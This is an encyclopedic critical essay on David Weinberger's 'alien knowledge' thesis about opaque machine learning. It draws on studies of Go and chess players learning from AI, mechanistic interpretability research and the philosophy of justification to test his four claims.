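# Criticisms of David Weinberger's "alien knowledge" thesis about opaque machine learning

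## What Weinberger claimed

The American writer and philosopher David Weinberger uses "alien knowledge" to mean correct answers from machine learning whose justification lies in the workings of a computer model and does not resemble human reasoning. Weinberger (2017) argued in *Alien knowledge* that people increasingly rely on such answers, and that the answers are knowledge even when nobody can follow how the machine reached them. He also concluded that the success of these machines has shown the world to be too complicated for humans to understand. Parts of this thesis conflict with the work of interpretability researchers, with much philosophy of science, and with the view that people deserve explanations for decisions about them.

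Weinberger earned a doctorate in philosophy at Toronto in 1979, taught philosophy for some years and then went into the software business. He co-wrote *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, a bestseller about the social nature of the internet, and has been affiliated since 2004 with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet. In the summer of 2018, after publishing the main statements of his thesis, he became a part-time writer-in-residence at Google, which has a stake in how regulators treat machine learning. He disclosed this within weeks. Weinberger (2018), in *Posts from inside Google*, described his first months with a research group there. In an earlier post, he wrote that Google expected him to be "an independent voice, an outsider on the inside". He held further positions at the company, with gaps, until 2024. When the magazine Aeon cut a footnote saying that his views were not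 necessarily Google's, Weinberger (2021), in *Dust Rising*, put the disclaimer on his blog instead.

### Neural networks, opacity and knowledge

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. One of Weinberger's examples is a program that recognises a handwritten 8. Its input is a list of numbers giving the darkness of each pixel. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and the last layer gives a score for "this is an 8".

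The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. To train the network, engineers run thousands of labelled pictures through it, measure how wrong each score is, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network recognises 8s it was not trained on.

Nobody in this process states a rule such as "two circles, one on top of the other". What the network has learned is spread across its weights. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and a first layer of 100 units, that layer alone has 78,400 weights. An engineer can print them all out and still have no idea why the network classified one scrawl as an 8 and another as a 3. Such a model is opaque because people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even when they can inspect all its numbers. An interpretable model, by contrast, is designed so that a person can see how each factor affects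 the output, as on a score sheet that adds points for age and blood pressure. Opacity is different from secrecy, since a company can hide a very simple formula or publish every weight of a network without making the network any clearer.

Weinberger contrasts these models with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which goes back to Plato. By this definition, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who correctly guessed the winner of the Preakness, an American horse race, may have believed the guess but did not know who would win. Weinberger asks what happens to that condition when the good reason is a mass of weights that no human can comprehend.

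### The essay of April 2017

The essay came out on 18 April 2017. The online technology magazine Backchannel ran it as "Alien Knowledge", and Wired ran it as "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand". It starts from a notorious 2008 article in which Chris Anderson, then Wired's editor, suggested that science could do without models if it had enough data. Weinberger thinks the dispute over that idea is out of date, because computers now build their own models, which may look nothing like the ones people would have built.

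His main example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, which had beaten one of the best players in the world. DeepMind trained it on thirty million board positions from 160,000 games between people. IBM's programmers had given their chess machine Deep Blue some general principles of good play. As Weinberger describes it, AlphaGo has no such principles to pass on and only works out which move is most likely to succeed from the exact position on the board. The "explanation" for a move may be the entire network of weighted connections, which no one could remember. He adds that even a person who could remember it would have learned nothing about Go, just as a diagram of a human player's neurons would not tell us why she played as she did.

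The comparison is fair, but it blurs the contrast Weinberger wants to draw. Human neurons are as unreadable as AlphaGo's weights, yet nobody calls a Go master's knowledge alien. The difference must be that the master can also give reasons, but Weinberger does not consider in the essay how closely those reasons match what went on in her head.

Weinberger then compares two older machines that used water to model complex systems. The first was a 200-acre scale model of the Mississippi basin, which drains 41 per cent of the United States. Captured Italian and German soldiers began building it for the US Army Corps of Engineers in 1943. Engineers released water at different points and watched which towns it reached. The model is credited with preventing floods in Omaha in 1952 that could have done $65 million of damage. The second was the MONIAC, a refrigerator-sized machine built by the New Zealand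 economist Bill Phillips in 1949, which sent coloured water through transparent pipes to simulate a national economy on Keynesian lines. It was less reliable than the river model. Weinberger attributes this to the MONIAC's reliance on a human theory, with only as many variables as it had tanks and valves, whereas the river model relied on physics without being limited by human understanding.

Weinberger admits that the river model relied on some theory. Its builders shrank the land 2,000 times horizontally but only 100 times vertically, and they left out the moon and the crops because they assumed, correctly, that neither would matter. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that we don't understand exactly why the model worked. It is also a little unfair to compare this model with one that uses water to represent money, since water behaves more like a river than like money.

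Weinberger then discusses an armillary from 1593 in the Galileo Museum in Florence. Its rings and gears represent the heavens as the ancient Greeks conceived them, with the Earth at the centre. When set up properly, it shows where the heavenly bodies are, although the model behind it is false. Weinberger says we would call it false even if it predicted exactly as well as Newton's laws, because we want a model to match the way the world works. In his view, we want this because we assume the world is knowable. He calls this assumption the knowability premise, and he thinks neural networks put it in doubt because they predict well without yielding general principles.

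Weinberger ends the essay by saying that the nature of the world is closer to the way computers and sensors represent it than to the way the human mind perceives it. His armillary example weakens this conclusion. If a machine can predict well while embodying a false picture, then a neural network's good predictions don't prove that the world resembles the network.

Weinberger is more open about the drawbacks of opaque models than his headlines suggest. He describes a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was generally more accurate than handmade models, but it rated asthmatics as low risk because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, where most survived. Sending them home would have been disastrous, and he says it takes a human to catch such a mistake. He also quotes an executive at FICO, the American credit-score company, where staff had compared prototype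 machine-learned scores with handmade ones and found no significant difference. American lenders must also tell rejected applicants why they fell short, which an opaque model makes harder. He expects society to forbid machine justification where it does too much social harm and to rely on it increasingly elsewhere.

### Four claims

The thesis comes apart into four claims. The first three are in the 2017 essay, and Weinberger added the last in January 2018.

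1. People can never understand some of the models that work.
2. The results of those models are still knowledge, with a justification that is alien to us.
3. The success of those models shows that the world itself is too complex to understand.
4. Society should govern such systems by their results and not by demanding explanations.

Weinberger states claim 1 with varying strength. The Wired headline contains the word "never", but editors usually write headlines, and Weinberger's own list of his publications gives the piece under the milder title. In the opening pages he writes that the models are "often beyond human comprehension", which leaves room for exceptions and perhaps for progress. But a few paragraphs later he describes, in his own words, a new type of knowledge in which the task of justification is "not just difficult or daunting but impossible", which is as strong as the headline.

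The two phrases are consistent if "often" describes how many models are beyond us and "impossible" describes our chances of understanding those models. This seems to be what he means, since he attributes the difficulty to the limits of the human brain, not the state of research. There are too many inputs, he argues, and their dependencies are too complex for anyone to grasp. Claim 1 is then a claim of essential opacity, meaning opacity that no human could overcome, rather than opacity that nobody has overcome yet. His argument does not fully support this claim because, although no one can hold millions of weights in their head, there could still be a shorter, accurate description of what the weights do.

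For claim 2, Weinberger relies on track record. He argues that we can tell AlphaGo's output is very likely knowledge because AlphaGo wins, and that we could say the same of self-driving cars if they had fewer accidents. He acknowledges that people already trust many things they can't check, such as the discovery of the Higgs boson, which took a whole network of scientists and machines. But he says one could at least in theory interview everybody involved in that discovery, while with a neural network there is nobody to interview. So he places knowledge outside the head altogether, drawing on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that thinking extends into the tools people use to think. On this view, if a shepherd who cannot count uses pebbles to keep track of his flock, the pebbles are part of his knowing.

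Claim 3 allows for laws of nature, even simple ones. It concerns what happens when everything acts on everything else at once. You need very little physics to sink a billiard ball, but to know its exact path you would have to account for the friction of each fibre of the felt, the pull of the moon, the light from the lamp and your opponent's breath. People manage by leaving out nearly all of these influences, and Weinberger takes the success of machines that leave out fewer as a sign of how much human knowledge omits.

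Weinberger made claim 4 nine months after the essay, in a Wired article, "Don't make AI artificially stupid in the name of transparency", and a longer paper, "Optimization over Explanation". A few days later, he summarized it in a blog post about software that predicts hospital deaths. He wrote that some transparency is better than none, but that in many cases "tools other than transparency" may assure us that a system serves our aims and principles of fairness.

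Some of these claims could be true even if others were false. If researchers decoded a network that now seems impossible to decode, claim 1 would be false for that network and claim 3 would lose some of its evidence, but claim 2 could still be true of the years before anyone decoded it. Claim 4 would still be worth arguing for even if explanations were possible, as long as they made the systems worse.

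### From *Everyday Chaos* to *Beautiful Particulars*

Weinberger had worked on the idea for years, publishing "To Know, but Not Understand" in The Atlantic in January 2012, and he has continued to develop it. *Everyday Chaos* (2019), his book for business readers, extended claim 3 from science to planning and strategy. Its chapter on prediction contrasts machine learning with traditional weather forecasting, which starts from known rules and calculates forward. In an excerpt published that April, *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding*, Weinberger (2019) argued that using the new tools requires us to stop insisting that we always understand how things happen. He wrote in the 2021 Aeon essay that "the world is the real black box", and in 2023 he published "A Plea for Inexplicability".

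In April 2018, Weinberger adapted Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion into a joke: "If an algorithm could talk, we could not understand it." He has kept this view now that chatbots can talk. In *Limiting AI's imagination*, Weinberger (2024) wrote that a chatbot asked why it says the Earth is round will give excellent reasons, but that it used none of them in composing its answer.

Weinberger's recent work is warmer in tone and deals more with "particulars", the many small facts that general laws pass over. In *AIs Can Help Humans Really See the World, Teach Us About Ourselves*, Weinberger (2025) grants that general laws "teach us a lot" but calls them imprecise. He gives the example of an AI system that predicted heart attacks from retinal scans, often better than other tests, for reasons nobody fully knows. In a February 2026 interview, Plutopia News Network's *David Weinberger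 on AI*, he weighed AI's strength in recognising patterns against hallucinations, bias, corporate power and energy costs. MIT Press published his *Beautiful Particulars* (2026) that autumn. In Harvard Book Store's description of the book, AI is "taking us past our millennia of reliance on laws and principles", which restates claim 3.

Weinberger seems to have withdrawn none of the four claims, but he has softened claim 1. Summing up his position in 2021, he wrote that what these models learn is "often not understandable by us", where in 2017 he had written "impossible".

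### Who has answered him

Most people who have discussed the thesis under Weinberger's name like it. Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, summarised the essay within days and did not dispute it. The knowledge-management writer David Gurteen, a long-standing admirer, recommended the 2019 excerpt in *Machine Learning and Complexity*. The education researcher Stephen Downes found that the Aeon essay "accords almost perfectly" with his own thinking. H2O's course reader *Internet & Society* (2019) included the essay as a set reading, with questions for students about the dangers of uninterpretable models and where we might accept them anyway.

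Rebuttals that name Weinberger are much harder to find. The arguments that most weaken his thesis come mostly from researchers and philosophers who write about opaque models in general and never mention him.

No point-by-point reply by Weinberger to any named critic has come to light either. His list of publications, which runs to March 2026, has no title that looks like one. He reports that about a dozen people read drafts of the Aeon essay and that "None of them agreed entirely", but not what they objected to. The closest he comes to an exchange is in his notes on an April 2018 talk by Ben Green, a critic of algorithms in criminal justice. Weinberger asked whether Green thought that risk-scoring tools drive out meaningful reform and so should not be used. Green answered, "Roughly, yes." Weinberger then asked what would follow if Green's experiments showed human judgements of risk to be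 more racially biased than the algorithm's, and Green conceded that they might. Claim 4 leads to this kind of question, since the question compares the machine with the people it would replace and considers only how each performs.

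## Can people learn to understand these models?

Weinberger's argument that nobody can ever understand some models relies heavily on AlphaGo, which doesn't produce maxims that a human student could learn. Professional Go players studied the new programs anyway, and their play improved.

### What Go players learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the improvement. They used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. A move's quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two percentages. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance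 of winning and the player's gives 49 per cent, the player's move scores 97.

The scores hardly rose for 66 years, then climbed steeply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs came out the following year. Players also became more adventurous. Before the programs, the move that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by about 0.6, which nearly closed the gap.

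The players had evidently learned something they could use in positions they had never seen, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. The players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

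Nobody has established what that something is. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the programs caused the improvement, though there is other evidence that they did. *Computers and chess masters*, a later review of the research, reports that Go players in the Korean army without access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. One might also object that KataGo rates the moves, so players who came to play more like it would score higher, but the moves it rates highly win games.

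Neither this study nor the chess study below is a reply to Weinberger, and he could accept the Go result. He wrote that someone who memorised AlphaGo's weights would learn nothing about Go, whereas the players learned from the programs' play, without explanations.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A second group of researchers studied the inner workings of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that human players lacked and could be taught.

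When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, with 16,384 in one layer the researchers used. They compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with those along lines it rejected, then searched for a set of as few weights as possible that gave the preferred line the higher total at every step. Each set was a candidate for a "concept", which they define as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help solve a task.

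The researchers filtered out candidate concepts that were useless or already familiar. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then played better in similar positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could explain them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

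Four grandmasters, named in the acknowledgements as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, took the lessons. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would have played. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. One improved from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

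In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where a black pawn can chase it away by advancing to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so this apparent waste of time lets White later give up the queen for only a knight and bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained that it provokes the pawn and gives White's own pawns a target. AlphaZero could not put this into a maxim, but a person who studied its play could, and another player could learn from it.

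Other ideas were harder to put into words. The researchers could describe one concept only as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they suspect a truly new concept would need a new word. The lessons also sometimes failed. One grandmaster solved a puzzle that involved preferring space to material, studied AlphaZero's analysis, and then missed the move in the next puzzle of the same type. The researchers think human players are too attached to rules such as getting the king to safety early.

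The study of grandmasters was small and had no comparison group. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to see how much any lesson would help. They didn't do this with the grandmasters, who may just have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) called AlphaZero's extra knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The abstract of the published version omits that phrase, probably rightly, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. Their success tells us little about the concepts that failed it, but it does show that people can come to understand some knowledge that was alien at first.

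### Reading a network that adds

You can learn from a program's moves without knowing how it computes them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs. One of their early successes was explaining how a network does clock arithmetic.

On a clock, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add this way on a clock with 113 hours. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it started getting nearly all the others right too, though nobody had given it a method.

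The researchers worked out the method from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Take adding 7 and 8 on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. The cosine and sine of 210 degrees are about −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 240 degrees are about −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the sum, and the second gives a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with these values is 90 degrees, which is three o'clock.

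The network still has to turn the angle back into a number. It does this by giving every possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the gap between that answer and the sum. A third identity supplies the score from quantities the network already has:

cos(s − c) = cos s · cos c + sin s · sin c

Here s is the angle of the sum and c the angle of the candidate answer. Three o'clock has no gap and scores 1. Two o'clock and four o'clock score 0.87, and nine o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

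A score of 0.87 is close to the right answer's 1, and on a clock with 113 hours the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network separates right from wrong answers more clearly by doing the same sum at several speeds. On a second clock whose hand moves 150 degrees an hour, three o'clock again scores 1, but two and four o'clock score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and no more than 1 for anything else. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five speeds.

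They tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five speeds from its output sharply increased its error, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's answers stayed just as accurate.

So what this network's weights do can be described briefly and accurately. Weinberger overlooks this possibility when he argues from the limits of the brain. He also tends to conflate being alien with being impossible to understand. The network's method is alien in his sense, since nobody learns to add by multiplying cosines, but people can understand it.

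A network that does clock arithmetic is much easier to explain than one that predicts who will die of pneumonia. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a task. They also knew the right answers to their problem, and its mathematics was already in textbooks. Even for clock arithmetic, an explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later findings that different training settings can lead to a different mechanism.

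### Large language models in late 2026

Researchers have since taken the same approach to large language models, the networks behind chatbots. For years they had trouble interpreting individual neurons, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, was that a network without enough neurons for every concept uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

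In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons describe its workings as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and that the autoencoders may therefore be unnecessary. They used the neurons to trace circuits from one end of the model to the other.

Nick Cammarata went much further in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, used to believe that networks were tangled, but now thinks the field misread its evidence. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026). Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them are with later design improvements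 and no change in size or training data. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls this a working hypothesis.

The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the Gospels. It adds the same word in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel is John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally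 stood for concepts related to the fact.

Newsroom America also cites two skeptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01 per cent. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent refer to different things. Someone could know the main function of most neurons and still have very little idea how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

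*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, showed that one model needs only a small share of its neurons at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 models. For each token (a word or part of one), inneratom-ai counted how many neurons a model had to keep for its predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfectly clear label, a person tracing how a model produced a single word would have far more labels to read in a bigger model.

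Advait Sarkar's 2022 paper, *Is Explainable AI a Race Against Model Complexity?*, offers the best recent support for Weinberger's view that there are too many factors for anyone to grasp. Sarkar suggested that explanation may never catch up with the growth of models. But people could still come to understand a model even if explanation lags behind that growth, and researchers now have AI to help them interpret models.

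Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, has changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could make AI safer within about 18 months. The change also reflects a more urgent need to inspect models, even incompletely, since Lindsey reports that newer ones are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

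### Weinberger's replies

Weinberger gave no argument for his joke about an algorithm that could talk, but he gave one in a July 2024 blog post. He had asked ChatGPT for answers with varying degrees of randomness, first about global warming and then about a unicorn meeting a narwhal. To his surprise, the answers about global warming varied more. He asked ChatGPT why and thought its answer was pretty good, but he warned that such an explanation "may have nothing to do with what actually went on".

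That is a sound warning, and Lindsey's team has a related worry, but it applies only to asking a model how it works. Nanda and colleagues instead read their network's weights to learn how it added, then broke parts of the network to check their reading. If chatbots can't reliably explain their own workings, researchers have more reason to do this kind of work.

In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) does not object to making models interpretable. He grants that interpretability can be "a powerful weapon against bias" and expects it to improve, though he thinks it may not be enough as models become more complex. But he criticizes the attitude behind the demand for explanations. In his view, Western culture has treated the ability to explain the world as a licence to control it, and so sees anything inexplicable as a failure. He would like people to see an explanation as a tool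 that is always approximate and need only be "accurate enough for the task that motivates it".

This is a sensible view of explanation, but it makes claim 1 harder to defend. By this standard, the grandmaster's remark about the pawn on h6 explains AlphaZero's move, and the clock with five speeds is an excellent explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network. Weinberger had already softened his wording by 2021, and he is more cautious still in this essay. He writes that "for now in any case" some useful models have some inexplicable elements, and he accepts that a thing may be inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet.

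What remains of claim 1 depends on what "understand" means. People can learn from a model without understanding its workings, as the Go players did. They can also understand part of a model, such as the neuron that adds "John", and this is becoming easier. Understanding a whole model is much harder, and researchers have come close only with very small networks. Nobody will ever hold all of a large language model in their head, but Weinberger doesn't think knowledge has to fit in a head. If the shepherd's pebbles are part of his knowing, a searchable catalogue of neurons and circuits could be part of a research team's understanding, even if no member had read more than a few pages. Large models may still turn out to have essential opacity, but the limited size of the human brain is not enough to prove it.

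## Does an unexplained prediction count as knowledge, and what does it show about the world?

Suppose the largest models stay opaque for good. People could still learn facts from them, much as they learn the time from watches they couldn't repair. Weinberger agrees, but he thinks that learning from such models changes what knowledge is. His argument in the 2017 essay has three premises:

1. To know something, a person needs a justification for believing it.
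2. The justification for a model's output is the model's inner workings.
3. Nobody can grasp the inner workings of some models that give correct results.

These premises seem to imply that nobody knows such a model's prediction is true, even when it is. Weinberger avoids this conclusion by arguing that the outputs are knowledge because the models work, so "knowledge cannot be a class of mental content" and part of it must be in the machines.

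### Trusting a record

Premise 2 is the weak one, because a model's inner workings cause its output but need not be anyone's reason for believing it. The linguist Norbert Hornstein, who answered the essay in *Explanation, prediction and control* (2017), gives the example of aspirin. People had plenty of evidence that it relieved headaches before they had any idea how, because those who took it felt better.

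Similarly, AlphaGo's moves deserve trust because it wins, as Weinberger himself writes, and anybody can count the wins. People have the same kind of justification for trusting a barometer, so the justification isn't alien.

This objection rests on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if no one can explain the process. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1929. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied it to computer simulations too long for anyone to follow. They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can vary the assumptions and see whether the results stay much the same. They can also look at how well similar simulations have done and ask experts in the field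 to judge the work.

Durán and Formanek were not responding to Weinberger, and some items on their list do not apply to neural networks. There are no equations to check a trained network against, so its record on real cases matters more.

Weinberger could reply that the wins only justify trust in AlphaGo generally, while the reason for choosing a particular move is still in the weights. That is true, but it matters more to someone who wants to learn Go than to someone who only wants to know whether the move is good. Still, AlphaGo's record is an average, so it can mislead about a single move.

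Say a hospital tests a model on 1,000 past patients whose data played no part in its training, and the model is right about 950 of them. Its accuracy on the test is 95 per cent. Another 1,000 patients would give a slightly different figure, and the usual formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. The hospital can be fairly confident that the model's accuracy on patients like these is between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent.

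It can't be confident about other patients. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 had a rare condition and the model was wrong about 25 of those. It would then be right about 97 per cent of everyone else but only half of this group, so the overall figure shouldn't reassure a doctor treating one of the 50. Every patient belongs to many groups, and reliabilists have never agreed on a rule for deciding which group's record counts. They call a general version of this difficulty the generality problem.

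Machine learning models are even less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, and an image network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. According to *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024), models learned from data generalise to cases like those in the data, while the best scientific explanations also apply to cases unlike any yet observed. General relativity, for example, predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

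Some tasks have no clear record of success to check. We can easily tell whether AlphaGo won, but not whether a company hired the best applicant. KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance*, a column that appears to be by Weinberger, gives hiring as a case where "we're not sure the computer's output is right or optimal". In *Indistinguishable from prejudice*, a blog post of 18 May 2017, Weinberger asked whether anyone could tell if a model that evaluates changes to tax law had learned from racially prejudiced data, and thought that we may well not be able to. If outputs must succeed to count as knowledge, these do not yet qualify.

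Some philosophers doubt that a good record of reliability is enough for science. Scientists constantly use results they can't check, trusting the colleagues who answer for those results. Inkeri Koskinen argued in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) that scientists can't properly trust an opaque model in this way because it is not an agent. Weinberger's remark that a neural network leaves nobody to interview is similar. Uwe Peters (2024) replied in *Living with Uncertainty* that trust in AI-based science does not need full transparency. Peters's position is more practical, since developers can answer for how they tested a model even if they can't explain each output.

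Weinberger returned to the definition of knowledge in *Knowledge in the Age of AI*, an August 2024 essay for the Drucker Forum, a management conference. He now required more than a justified true belief. The person must also understand the justification, and the belief must belong to a framework of other knowledge. For example, someone who knows from the whistle that a kettle is boiling also knows that flames heat things. Machine learning provides neither the understanding nor the framework. Weinberger expects people to change their idea of knowledge in response, rather than conclude that machine learning doesn't produce it.

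His example is a doctor who tells a healthy-looking patient that he has a 75 per cent chance of a heart attack within five years. The prediction comes from a system that has proved reliable, though no one can figure out how it works. Reliabilism covers this case without a new idea of knowledge. If about three quarters of the people who got that score went on to have heart attacks, the doctor knows the risk. She doesn't know that this patient will have one, and she can't tell him why he is at risk or what to do about it. The patient has good reason to want both, but his complaint is about a lack of understanding rather than a lack of knowledge.

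### Opacity and understanding

The strong form of claim 1 requires essential opacity, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he called a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know everything about it that is relevant to whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque to them if they could never know all the relevant facts, given their nature.

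Large networks may well meet this definition, since no human could go through every step of their computations. But an ordinary weather simulation also has too many steps for anyone to follow, and meteorologists know its equations. Essential opacity in this sense is therefore older than deep learning and is compatible with a good deal of understanding. Humphreys also did not argue for keeping science within human limits. *More-than-human science* recounts that he foresaw an "automated scenario" in which computers take over science completely.

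How much detail an explanation needs depends on which details affect the result. An engineer can understand the pressure in a tyre without following each molecule of air. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a theory of the important properties and statistics of neural networks is emerging. Such a theory might explain a lot about networks without accounting for every weight. *Quick paper review*, on the Alignment Forum, calls their paper more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment and finds pessimism about such theories "basically everywhere".

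Other philosophers think opacity is the wrong thing to worry about. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argued that people can understand a phenomenon using a model they don't fully understand. Her first example is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. He repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, although the rule required only 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours to match it.

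People can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without knowing which coin moved when, or whether the coins were on a board or in a computer. But they need to know whether people move house for the same reason the coins do. Without evidence of that, the model showed only how segregation could happen, not why it does. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and she thinks it limits understanding far more than opacity does.

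The same test applies to Deep Patient, a network that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions from medical records more accurately than competing models. Whether doctors can learn about schizophrenia from it depends on evidence that the patterns it uses relate to the illness and not, for instance, to the habits of the clinics that kept the records. Sullivan adds in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) that the amount of evidence needed depends partly on the consequences of being wrong, as with the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low risk.

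Sullivan does not discuss Weinberger in making this argument, but it partly supports him because it allows that people can learn about the world from an opaque model. Researchers would still have to find out roughly which features the model relies on, then look for outside evidence about those features. High accuracy shows that a model has found some pattern in its data, but claim 3 also requires knowing what that pattern corresponds to in the world, which accuracy doesn't show.

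### From "it works" to the world

In the 2021 Aeon essay, Weinberger imagines DeepMetab, a model that predicts the human body's reactions so well that doctors and hypochondriacs consult it, though nobody understands it. People could see its inexplicability as a drawback they accept in exchange for useful predictions. Or they could see it as a truth about the world, on the grounds that such models work because they are "better at reading the world than we are". The essay builds on the second view. In 2023, Weinberger gave a keynote on the subject to business executives in Cannes, which Pepping (2023) introduced in *Executive Summit ’23* as "Knowledge without Understanding".

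Weinberger stated the inference most clearly in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, where he wrote that the obvious implication of a model that works is that it has "uncovered something truthful about the world" that is too complex to explain. He added that this is only sometimes so. In those cases, the complexity of the model reflects the complexity of the data, which reflects the complexity of the world, but in other cases either link can fail.

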